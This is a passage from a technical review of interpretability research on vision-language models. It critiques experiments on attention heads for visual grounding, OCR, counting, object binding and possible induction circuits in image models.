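In three pairs of the VLMs, both models have the same language backbone but different vision encoders, projectors and instruction tuning. The visual retrieval heads within each pair are largely in the same places. The top 20 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have 18 in common, and those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have 15. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average.

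Park and colleagues then found the heads in one model and masked the heads with the same numbers in its partner. Masking the heads chosen from LLaVA-NeXT lowered Magma-8B's score from 68.8% to 0.0%. Masking the heads chosen from Magma lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score from 85.8% to 5.8%, about the same as masking the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT itself (5.0%). Magma's result is odd because its score was lower than when the heads found in Magma itself were masked (7.8%). A few of 500 misplaced boxes should still overlap the target by luck, so Magma's output may also have broken down in some other way.

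The models in each pair began with the same language model, and the transfer implies that something in this backbone must influence which heads take on the role. But the models need not have inherited heads that already retrieved information before training on images. The heads' initial weights might only have made them easy to train for this role, and similar training data could have pushed both models in the same direction.

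Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, and found that 46 of the top 58 text retrieval heads were the same, when about three would be expected by chance. Learning to process images therefore left most text retrieval heads in place, but this comparison did not include the heads that retrieve images. Across six VLMs, the top heads for text and for images overlapped by 51% on average (range 18% to 64%). Some image retrieval heads may therefore have begun as text retrieval heads, but the origin of the others is unknown.

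One could test inheritance by giving the text-only backbone several written descriptions of objects and asking about one of them. If the heads that attend to the correct description later became the visual retrieval heads, that would be better evidence than an overlap between two VLMs. A more decisive experiment would freeze the backbone and train only the projector. If the resulting VLM could locate objects, and lost this ability when the same heads were masked, those heads must already have been capable of grounding, because their weights had not changed. Resetting the heads before multimodal training would show whether the inheritance matters. If the VLM developed equally good grounding heads elsewhere, the original ones were not necessary.

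### A harder control than random heads

Removing twenty random heads is a weak control. In the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely, fewer than 15% of heads scored above a negligible level for attending to the correct region, so a random set of twenty would contain at most three of them on average. Bi and colleagues also describe a distinct class of heads that focus on visual content. Removing heads outside that class should do little harm to vision, even if the model doesn't depend on any particular heads within it.

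The layer matters too. The visual retrieval heads of the four models lie in layers 14 to 20 of 28, or 17 to 24 of 36, and a head in the middle of a network may be more important than one near the end whatever it attends to. Li and colleagues checked for this in their picture-finding task with Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Heads masked (58 in each case) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Random | 35.7% |
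| Random, from the same layers as the detected heads | 22.8% |
| Detected image retrieval heads | 0.0% |

Switching off random heads from the right layers caused more than half of the total drop. Park and colleagues report no such control. Switching off random heads would probably do less damage in their experiments, which involve 20 heads and single photographs, but the comparison would better measure what is special about the selected heads.

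Their comparison with other types of head partly answers the objection. They masked localization heads, text retrieval heads, heads that find evidence in document images, and OCR heads, which Baek, Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, identify as recognising text in images. In all four models, masking the visual retrieval heads reduced grounding accuracy more than masking any other type. A head can therefore attend to images without being essential for this task.

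This comparison favors visual retrieval heads, because Park and colleagues chose them using correct boxes and then tested them on boxes, while Kang and colleagues selected localization heads without knowing the correct region. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers that attend to the image just as much, but to the wrong part of it.

Gandikota and Bau compared localization heads with their own gaze heads by redirecting attention instead of deleting it. In their test with six-panel comics on Qwen3-VL-8B, redirecting ten gaze heads succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for localization heads and 9.8% for random heads from layers 20 to 35. With 100 heads, the figures were 83.1%, 60.2% and 14.6%. Localization heads therefore influence the answer, but less efficiently than gaze heads.

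The test may understate the grounding heads' influence. Gandikota and Bau averaged each head's attention maps over questions about all six panels before measuring how compact the attention was. If a head's attention moves correctly from panel to panel, its average map looks spread out, so their version of the method would reject some of the heads that do the task best. Kang and colleagues instead measured compactness separately for each image and expression.

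### Missing information or a damaged model

Masking a head with zeros can also disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Li and colleagues saw this kind of damage increase as they masked more image retrieval heads in experiments on long documents. The share of answers that consisted of endless repetition was 1.0% with the top 1% of these heads masked, 6.4% with the top 5%, and 28.4% with the top 10%.

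Park and colleagues mask about 2% of heads, and their models still format boxes correctly, which suggests that the masking mostly doesn't cause a general breakdown. The comparison with other head types also supports this a little, because setting 20 localization heads to zero is also unnatural but does less harm. It doesn't settle the question, since some heads write much larger vectors than others, and removing those disrupts later layers more. Replacing each head's output with its average would remove most of this uncertainty.

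Li and colleagues blocked only their 58 heads' attention from the question and answer to the evidence, leaving the rest of each head intact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% for hidden sentences and from 55% to 0% for hidden pictures. This links the damage to the loss of that specific attention, which masking the heads entirely cannot do.

Redirecting gaze heads shows that they can determine an answer, not only that removing them spoils one. In Gandikota and Bau's experiments, redirection also worked on ordinary photographs. When they pointed gaze heads at an object's box and asked what was there, the model named the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they used other heads. When they changed the target every 50 tokens during a longer description of a comic strip, the model finished with one panel and moved on to the next one they had chosen. It still numbered its descriptions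 in the usual order, so different components seem to handle the numbering and the visual content.

Redirection is also a strong intervention. It adds a number δ to a head's scores for the target panel and subtracts δ from its scores for the rest of the image. Setting δ = 10 multiplies the ratio between the target's weight and that of any other patch by e²⁰, nearly 500 million, so hardly any attention can remain elsewhere in the image. Gandikota and Bau stress that this setting, with 79.8% success, works almost as well as the much larger value in their main experiment. With δ = 1, which multiplies the ratio by about 7, success fell to 33.2%, twice the rate expected by chance. The heads strongly control the answer when their attention is changed drastically, but a moderate change has a modest effect.

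### What the heads write

None of these controls shows what a visual retrieval head writes. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, attention mainly shows where the evidence comes from. A head that attends to a mug might write the mug's position, its colour, or a signal that makes later heads attend to the same place. Comparing it with other head types doesn't help, because the comparison measures only lost accuracy.

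Activation patching can narrow this down. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model was shown the goat and asked to choose between "puppy" and "goat", while one head's output at one token was replaced with its output for the puppy picture. The effect is the change in the difference between the two scores, "puppy" minus "goat". If the "puppy" score rises from 2 to 2.5 and the "goat" score falls from 5 to 4.5, the difference rises from −3 to −2, so the effect is 1. A large effect means the head's output contains information that distinguishes the two pictures.

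Earlier work had corrupted images with random noise, which produces inputs unlike any the model normally receives. In BLIP, tests with noise showed a role for only the last feed-forward layers, whereas tests with matched pairs also showed a role for the middle layers. The pairs are not perfectly controlled, since two real photographs also differ in their backgrounds.

Golovanevsky and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older VLM whose text attends to the image through cross-attention. They used three sets of questions, about objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions, and looked for heads with unusually large effects on all three. They also ran a version in which the answer options changed instead of the picture. In BLIP, three cross-attention heads stood out, and the researchers assigned each a role from its attention map:

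- Head 0 of layer 3 attends from a noun to the object it names. For facial expressions it attends to the mouth.
- Head 3 of layer 5 avoids the named object and attends to outlier patches, the sinks of the image encoder.
- Head 11 of layer 0 avoids the outliers and spreads its attention evenly over the remaining patches. It had a large effect only when the answer options changed.

The second of these heads shows why it is risky to infer a head's output from its attention. It attends away from the puppy, yet patching its output between the two pictures changes the model's preference for "puppy". It may get information about the puppy from the outlier patches, which can hold information about the whole image. Its rule also fails on faces, where it avoids the outliers instead, so no single short description of the head passes the attention test.

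In LLaVA, the heads that mattered under both kinds of change all reduced attention to outliers, and none picked out the object. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads, unlike LLaVA's self-attention heads, connect words with image regions. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because Kang and colleagues obtained accurate bounding boxes from three heads of the same LLaVA model, and LLaVA-NeXT, a later related model, can hardly locate anything without its 20 visual retrieval heads.

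The conclusion is based on the attention maps of about seven heads, chosen because they matter for changes in the text as well as in the picture. Another dozen LLaVA heads had large effects only when the picture changed. These are more plausible candidates for grounding, but the study doesn't describe what they attend to. Neither of the two heads that Kang and colleagues selected most often is in either group, possibly because of the task. A model can identify the contents of a photograph of one puppy or one face without finding a particular region, whereas "the mug on the left" requires it to choose between objects.

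The two studies do agree that information about the image has to arrive just before the answer. Patching LLaVA's heads at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the last text before the answer, changed the score difference by as much as 0.4, compared with at most 0.016 at the word for the correct option. Park and colleagues likewise found the most important heads by measuring attention at the point where the model produces its answer.

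The same method could show what visual retrieval heads write. One pair of pictures would show a mug in the same place, red in one picture and blue in the other. A second pair would show the same red mug, on the left in one picture and on the right in the other. If patching the heads moved the box in the second pair but left the colour unchanged in the first, the heads would be writing the object's location. The large losses on attribute questions would then mean that other heads read the colour and depend on the visual retrieval heads for its location.

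## Heads that read text in images and count objects

A visual counterpart of the copying head would attend to text in an image and raise the probability of writing that text. VLMs need something like this for optical character recognition (OCR), such as transcribing a scanned page.

When a head copies from text, the source and the output are the same token. Copying from an image needs an extra step, because the image token for a patch that shows the digit 7 starts out as pixel colours. Earlier layers must recognise the digit and store the result in the image token before a head can copy the "7".

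### OCR heads and text retrieval heads

Baek and colleagues looked for OCR heads with a visual version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a passkey or a sentence in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images, and asked the model to find it. An image token counts as evidence if its patch has an IoU above 0.1 with the box around any character of the answer. When the model writes a token of the answer, a head scores a hit if it attends most to an evidence token. Like the retrieval score for text, a head's OCR score is the fraction of the answer's tokens with a hit. To count as an OCR head, a head must score above 0.1 both on average and in at least 10% of 1,200 trials.

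With ordinary text as input, 3% to 6% of heads in the Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 models qualified as retrieval heads. An average of 91.3% more heads qualified with images, and the researchers concluded that OCR involves more of the model. But a high OCR score is also easier to get, because attention to any part of the answer counts, whereas text retrieval requires the most-attended token to be identical to the one being written. A head could get a perfect OCR score by attending to the first digit of the passkey while the model writes all the others.

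Baek and colleagues also argue that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct, because the two sets have a low Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one). It was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. These values are low partly because the sets differ in size. If there are 91.3% more OCR heads than retrieval heads, the similarity cannot exceed 0.52, even if every retrieval head is also an OCR head. Assuming that ratio holds for both models, about 75% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B are also OCR heads, and about 34% in InternVL2-8B.

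The masking results are better evidence for a difference. The table shows scores after masking 20 heads. The first two tasks require reading documents as images, and the other two provide the documents as text.

| Model and task | No masking | OCR heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, multi-page DocVQA | 69.1 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
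| Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HotpotQA | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, multi-page DocVQA | 35.0 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, Natural Questions | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B, HotpotQA | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

OCR heads matter mainly for images of text, and retrieval heads mainly for plain text, but their roles partly overlap. In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking retrieval heads also harmed document reading. InternVL2-8B, however, could answer Natural Questions, a plain-text task, without its retrieval heads.

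Characters that look alike tend to share OCR heads. In Qwen2-VL-7B, "1" and "i" share four of their top five heads, and "9", "g" and "q" share three. Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads encode visual similarity. But two of the three heads shared by "9", "g" and "q" are also among the four shared by "1" and "i", even though the two groups look quite different, so some of these heads probably respond to most characters.

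### Copying a page character by character

*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter score while models transcribed whole passages, tables and formulas. A head scores a hit only if its most-attended token lies on the characters the model is currently writing.

Under this definition, OCR heads largely overlap with text retrieval heads. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 heads of each kind had 13 in common for passages, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, compared with about one expected by chance. Masking the top 20 text retrieval heads raised the error in transcribed passages from 0.11 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking the top 20 OCR heads for passages cut recall on a text retrieval test from 0.91 to 0.36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, text retrieval depended less on OCR heads. Masking 27 OCR heads for passages lowered recall only from 1.00 to 0.97, though masking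 those for tables lowered it to 0.41.

These results qualify the claim that OCR heads are distinct but don't refute it, because the two studies tested models of different sizes on different tasks. Transcription requires a model to copy one token after another, much like text retrieval, whereas answering a question about a document may require more than copying.

Huangfu and colleagues also tested what the heads write. They made pairs of images that differ in a single character, such as a 7 instead of a 1. They kept each head's attention from the first image but replaced its values at the character's patches with those from the second. In Qwen2-VL-2B, this raised the score of the second character relative to the first by an average of 4.5 in passages, compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. The score shifted toward the second character for every pair. The heads therefore copy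 the identity of the character they attend to.

The shift wasn't large enough to change the model's output, so other components also contribute. Replacing values at distant patches had almost no effect, which the researchers take as evidence that the heads select information from the right place. This control is weak because images that differ in one character have nearly the same values everywhere else.

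OCR heads pass all three tests for a simple operation reasonably well. In three models built for OCR, the top 20 heads selected from two separate sets of pages had at least 19 in common. In one of these models, GLM-OCR, masking such heads lowered the table score by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masking random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.03. The short rule doesn't explain how the head's query comes to match the next character on the page rather than one the model has already written.

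### Finding evidence in long documents

To answer a question about a long document, a model must first find the relevant passage, which may not contain the words of the answer. *VERA* (Pei, Li et al., 2026) rendered long texts as images and searched for heads that attend to the supporting passage. A head's score is the share of its attention on the passage divided by the share of the image that the passage covers. If a passage covers 1% of the image and receives 10% of a head's attention, the score is 10.

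For ordinary VLMs, they measured attention as the model generated its first token. Reasoning models often generate text before retrieving visual evidence, so for these they used the first token the model predicted with high uncertainty. They called a head a visual evidence retrieval head if its score was above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in the model. Fewer than 1.65% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B qualified. That percentage depends on the highest score, since one exceptionally high score would raise the threshold.

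Masking the top five of these heads lowered the average score on four question sets by 4.10 points. Masking five random heads lowered it by 0.66, and masking five OCR heads lowered it by 0.45. More than half of the 4.10-point drop came from one set, Qasper, where the score fell from 28.4 to 18.8. Pei and colleagues conclude that finding evidence and recognising characters rely on different heads. But five heads may be too few to show this. In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking five OCR heads lowered the DocVQA score by only 2.2 points, while masking 20 lowered it by 16.6.

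The researchers also used the heads to improve the models' answers. They took the 20 image patches that these heads attended to most, added the corresponding lines to the prompt as text, and asked the question again. Scores rose by a relative 21.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.1% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Adding random lines raised them by 1.1% and 4.1%, so the heads locate useful passages. However, the added lines came from the original text, so the method also corrected anything in them that the model had misread.

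### Counting in two stages

Counting differs from copying text because no single patch shows how many objects there are. Visual retrieval heads help with counting, since masking them lowers accuracy on counting questions, but the model must still count the objects after finding them. Averaging over identical objects does not necessarily preserve their number, a problem that also applies to CLIP's "counting" head.

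Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, tested counting with images of one to ten black dots on a white background. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the dots correctly in 76.1% of images and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 24.1%. To find the important heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots and patched one head's output at a time from one image to the other. Patching changed the score difference between the two answers by more than 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads.

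They then decoded what each head writes with HeadLens, a refinement of the logit lens. If z is a head's mixture of values, HeadLens computes

word scores = U · norm(T(W_O z))

Here W_O z is what the head adds to the residual stream. T is a learned translator, a matrix plus a constant vector, that converts vectors from the head's layer into the form used at the end of the model. Each layer has its own translator, trained to predict the model's final output from the combined output of all the layer's heads. The last two steps, rescaling and multiplying by the unembedding matrix U, are the same ones the model uses.

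The decoded words can be misleading for heads with very small outputs. The translator adds the same constant for every head in a layer, and the rescaling enlarges small vectors. Such a head may therefore decode to a number with high confidence, even though the number comes mostly from the constant. The patching results matter because they show which heads affect the answer.

Che and colleagues divide the important heads into two main groups. Routing heads put more than 50% of their attention on the image but do not directly encode the number. Aggregation heads generally attend less to the image, and their top decoded word is the correct number more than 10% of the time. The table shows seven of the 20 most important heads.

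| Layer and head | Importance | Attention on image | Share of image attention on dots | Correct number is top word | Correct number in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 26% | 0% | 10% |
| 18, 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| 19, 17 | 0.10 | 94% | 48% | 5% | 10% |
| 19, 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 11% | 14% | 30% |
| 22, 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 9% | 48% | 68% |
| 26, 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 2% | 77% | 92% |
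| 26, 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 3% | 55% | 83% |

The first three are clear routing heads and the last two are clear aggregation heads, but the two in the middle meet both thresholds. One of them, head 23 of layer 19, is the paper's main example of a routing head, even though its top decoded word in that example is "three". According to the paper's main text, routing heads should produce number words, but according to its appendix, they don't directly encode numbers. The 10% threshold is also low, because a head that always decodes to "1" is right 10% of the time if all ten counts are equally common. Head 8 of layer 26 does decode to "1" whenever any object is present.

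### Three dots, step by step

Each image in this experiment has a grid of 12 by 12 cells, and each cell becomes one image token. If an image contains three dots, three of its 144 tokens contain a dot. The model is prompted for the number of dots.

In the first stage, head 1 of layer 16 attends from the end of the prompt to the image. On average, 26% of its image attention falls on the dots. In an image with three dots, this share means that each dot token gets about 16.5 times as much attention as a blank one. If a fourth dot had the same attention score, the share on dots would rise to 32%, and a fifth would raise it to 37%. The head's output therefore moves from "blank" towards "dot" as the number of dots grows, so it contains information about quantity, although HeadLens finds no number word in it.

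In the second stage, head 26 of layer 26 puts only 3% of its attention on the image. Earlier layers have moved the result to text tokens, and the head gets its information mostly from these. Its output decodes to "three".

This explanation of the first stage would also fit the models' errors. The share rises by six percentage points from three dots to four, but by less than three from nine to ten, so larger numbers are harder to tell apart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is likewise precise for small numbers and approximate for larger ones. But nobody has checked whether the head's output changes in this way. The image tokens might instead build up a running count, as earlier work cited by Che and colleagues suggests, and the head might just copy it.

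Patching whole groups of tokens supports the two-stage order. When Che and colleagues replaced all image tokens before layer 15 with those from an image with a different number of dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually switched to the other image's answer. In later layers, this worked less and less well, while replacing only the last prompt token became effective and worked best at layer 23. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token didn't gain it. The researchers suspect that LLaVA never fully learned this route.

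The experiments don't show that the routing heads supply the aggregation heads with information. One could test this by patching the routing heads and checking whether the numbers decoded from the aggregation heads change.

The researchers also tried to improve the models' counting by training them on 8,000 images of dots and polygons. They rewarded certain layers for attending to the objects and sharpened the attention of the counting heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic generated images and from 58.8% to 64.2% on photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 54.3% to 60.1% on the generated images but only from 31.9% to 32.6% on photographs.

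For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on the same images produced more than half of each gain. Sharpening the counting heads added 2.5 points on the generated images and 0.8 on photographs. The researchers did not test sharpening other heads for comparison, so these gains are weak evidence that they had found the right ones.

### Heads labelled "reasoning"

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses much broader labels. Its dataset, CogVision, contains 1,409 questions broken down into 5,744 smaller ones, each with one of eight labels: low-level vision (such as colour and shape), high-level vision (such as objects and scenes), recall of visual knowledge, extraction of information from language, recall of language knowledge, mathematical reasoning, inference, and decision-making.

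For each head and function, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives the head's output while the model answers. The probe distinguishes questions of one type, such as mathematics, from all the others. Across six VLMs, few heads gave accurate probes. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads gave a probe accuracy above 90% for any function.

In most cases, masking the top 10% of heads for a function hurt performance far more than masking random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on mathematical questions was 65.9% after random masking and 0% after masking the selected heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on high-level vision questions was 84.6% after random masking and 73.2% after masking the selected heads. Masking the heads selected for a function also harmed that function more than masking heads selected for an unrelated one.

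The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the mathematics heads' outputs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with averages from other types of question, accuracy was 37.2%, but it was 2.4% when they scaled the outputs almost to zero. On OK-VQA, a separate test of knowledge about photographs, masking the high-level vision heads reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 54% to 7%. The other five models' scores changed by at most three points.

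A successful probe does not show that a head reasons. Mathematical questions often have numbers as answers, so a probe could recognise these questions from the output of a head that only copies digits. The researchers checked that the question types overlapped in phrasing and length, but their answers could still differ. The probes also received the average output of all heads in the layer, so high accuracy may partly reflect the other heads' output.

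More fundamentally, "inference" doesn't specify an operation, meaning which tokens the head attends to and how its output depends on them, so the attention and output tests can't check it. Masking shows that the model relies on something from the head, which could be a digit, an object's location, or a signal that the question is about arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads were selected for more than one function, as expected if some supply basic information that many tasks require.

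### When a task needs several heads in sequence

A better way to explain a complex task is to break it into steps and test each one. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) does this for the binding problem, which is how a model tracks which properties belong to the same object. An image with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle, so a list of properties cannot distinguish them.

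They found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's location as an index that links its properties. Suppose a red square is on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a". The model completes it in three steps:

1. In layers 5 to 15, the words "red square" acquire the location of the object they describe, left.
2. In layers 18 to 21, position ID heads attend from the final "a" to the words for the object already mentioned. They help to put the location of the remaining object, right, into the vector of "a".
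3. In layers 21 to 27, feature retrieval heads attend from "a" to the patches on the right and write the properties found there, such as "blue".

To separate the last two steps, Assouel and colleagues patched individual heads at the final "a" using two kinds of image pair. In the first, the objects swapped places. Patching a position ID head from the swapped image shifted the answer towards "red", because the missing object was on the left in the swapped image and the red square is on the left in the original. In the second, a different object replaced the blue circle in the same place. Patching a feature retrieval head then shifted the answer towards the new object's colour. Location and colour therefore depend on different heads, at least for this task.

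A further experiment tested whether location controls the last step. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys of patches at two locations, across images with different objects. This difference mostly reflects location, because the objects' own properties average out. They added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other, then asked the model for the colour of a shape. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. It was far less effective in earlier layers.

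No description of a single head explains how the model finds the missing object. "Attends to the object not yet mentioned" would accurately predict a feature retrieval head's attention, but the head relies on earlier components to locate that object. If they supply the wrong location, it retrieves the wrong colour. Calling a position ID head a copying head would also be incomplete, because the head attends to the words for the square, which carry the location "left", but the model ends up with "right". With nine objects, the model must combine eight locations to find the ninth, and the study doesn't explain how.

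The sequence also helps show where errors arise. With 16 objects in a grid, the model identified the missing one 79% of the time when the objects were distinct, but only 59% of the time when many shared a colour or shape. The model's vectors also represented the missing object's location less clearly in these harder images. Assouel and colleagues replaced the final token's vector at layer 18 with an average from easier images in which the missing object was in the same place, and accuracy on the harder images rose to 70%. Since the replacement supplied the correct location, the improvement shows that location errors cause some of the mistakes. It does not explain why the model gets the location wrong when objects look alike.

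## Whether induction heads and circuits found in language models appear in vision

The sequence of heads that Assouel and colleagues traced is a circuit, a set of components that work together. Induction, the best-known circuit in language models, needs only two heads, so it is a convenient test of whether these circuits also form in models that process images.

### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

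If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. After "vintage cars … vintage", for example, it promotes "cars". This takes three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to A and writes A's identity into B's vector. That vector now holds both B's own identity and that of its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the second A into a query that matches any token whose predecessor was A. B fits, so the head attends to B.
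3. The induction head's value-output matrix copies B, which raises B's score as the next token.

To see how the heads fit together, let t_j be the vector for token j's identity and M the previous-token head's value-output matrix. After the first step, token j holds t_j + M t_{j−1}. If W is the induction head's query-key matrix, the score from the last token i to token j includes the term

t_iᵀ W M t_{j−1}

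Training can shape W and M so that this term is large when t_{j−1} equals t_i, that is, when token j follows an earlier copy of the current token. The rule works for any A and B, including random ones.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer is not enough, because B and the second A initially share no information. A first-layer head could match the second A with the first, but it could not use that match to find the B that follows the first A.

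*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's probability (copying). The paper also proposes a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier pair of tokens only resembles the current pair. A vision model would need this version because two patches of a photograph are almost never identical.

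### What language models lose without induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without a change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability. They had causal evidence for small models but mainly correlational evidence for large ones.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, looked for induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and scored each head by its attention to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

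They then gave the model ten labelled examples of an abstract task. Sequences that repeat a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and random sequences had the label "Bar". The intact Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly, where chance is 50%. The table shows its accuracy after three interventions.

| Intervention | On 1% of heads | On 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the induction heads' outputs with averages | 59.7% | 51.5% |
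| Block only these heads' induction attention | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Replace random heads in the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

The paper's headline figure of about 32% comes from the drop of 31.6 percentage points in the first row. The second row is better evidence for the mechanism, because there the heads were blocked only from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones, and this alone caused about four fifths of the loss.

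Language models also learn from examples through function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds little overlap between these heads and induction heads, and attributes few-shot learning (learning a task from a few examples) mainly to function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that masking function-vector heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than masking induction heads does, though masking induction heads hurts the prediction of tokens late in a text more. An image model could therefore learn from examples without induction heads.

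### What the counterpart would be in an image

Joseph, working with Nanda, listed "Are there induction heads in vision?" as an open problem in 2024. The usual definition of an induction head doesn't apply to a ViT, because attention runs in both directions and no patch comes next. Joseph also suggested that the answer might depend on the training objective. This seems likely, because a ViT that classifies complete images has no missing patch to fill by copying.

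A model that fills in hidden patches could use a circuit like an induction head. Suppose a blue tile on a wall always sits to the right of a red one, and one blue tile is hidden. An offset head could copy information about each patch's left neighbour into that patch, including the hidden one. A later head could then match "red on the left" at the hidden patch with the same record at a visible blue tile, and copy blue. In text, the current token supplies the query, but a hidden patch has no content of its own, so it must first receive information from its neighbours.

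*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found an induction circuit in small language models that fill in masked tokens and attend in both directions. In the first layer, one head writes the previous token into each position and another writes the next token. Induction heads in the second layer use this information to find a matching place elsewhere in the text and copy the token from there. They put 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention on the correct source, compared with about 0.03 for the next-highest head. In a representative run, removing either of the two first-layer heads weakened induction far more than removing any other head in that layer. Induction can therefore occur with bidirectional attention, although it is harder to define.

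The offset heads that Walmer and colleagues found in ViTs could perform the first step. This is weak evidence for the whole circuit, because such heads could serve many other purposes. One could test for the second step by filling an image with random patches, copying a block of them to another place, and hiding one patch in the copy. An induction head should attend from the hidden patch to its original. The distance between the blocks would have to vary across images, or a head with a fixed offset could pass. Masking the offset heads should then stop the induction head from attending to the original patch.

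ViTs may also contain "composition circuits" analogous to induction, according to a conjecture in a short forum post. An early head would attend to the patches around a central one, and a later "composition head" would gather their features into the central patch. A feed-forward layer could then recognise, for example, that a green diagonal next to a green curve is a grasshopper's head. The post's evidence is that attention is concentrated near each patch in early layers and spreads out from about layer 8 or 9, but the author had not looked for composition heads.

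That evidence fits almost any account in which a ViT combines local details before it processes the whole image. It's also unclear why the circuit would need a second head, because the first can already write the neighbours' features into the central patch. The proposal lacks induction's distinctive step of using a match in context to find content elsewhere. Even if composition circuits exist, they would be closer to a convolution than to induction.

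### Models that fill in or generate images

I found no study of induction heads in encoders trained to reconstruct masked patches, such as MAE and BEiT. A search for them should cover more than the encoder, because MAE processes the hidden patches only in a small decoder, which users normally discard after training. A circuit that fills in those patches could be in that decoder.

The nearest result comes from *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024), which studies MAE-VQGAN, a model that fills in missing parts of images. A single picture can specify a task for the model by showing an example input, its output and a new input, with the new output left blank. The paper identifies internal activations, called task vectors, that can replace the example. With these vectors patched in, the model performed the task without a demonstration. Unlike in language models, the vectors were spread across both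 the encoder and the decoder. They resemble the outputs of function-vector heads, but the result leaves open whether any head matches the new input with the example and copies from it.

Autoregressive image models, such as Image GPT and Parti, generate an image one token at a time with nearly the same architecture as a language model. The original definition of induction applies to them unchanged, and the test with repeated random tokens should work too, but no study appears to have run it on such a model. If the tokens are ordered row by row, a model with only the standard induction circuit could continue a pattern along a row, but it would need additional heads to use the match with the row above.

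### VLMs that learn from examples with images

The backbone of a VLM has a causal mask and usually began as a language model, so it probably contains induction heads before it processes its first image. Whether these heads also work when the examples contain pictures remains to be shown. If a prompt shows one bird labelled "Foo", another labelled "Bar", and then a new picture of the first species, an induction head that works on pictures would attend to "Foo" and copy it.

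Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified version of this task in two-layer transformers. Each prompt contained eight examples followed by a query. Each example had one vector from each of two artificial "modalities", plus a label. The test classes were absent from training, so the model could find the right label only in the prompt. Attention maps showed the two expected steps. A first-layer head attended from each token to the one before it, and a second-layer head attended from the query to the correct label. The strength of this circuit rose and fell with accuracy.

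The model seems to have reused an existing circuit for the second modality. After training on 8,192 classes in the first modality, it needed only 256 classes in the second to learn well from mixed examples. When Huang and colleagues trained on both modalities from the start, the diversity of the second mattered more. The second modality's vector came directly before the label, where a previous-token head would pick it up.

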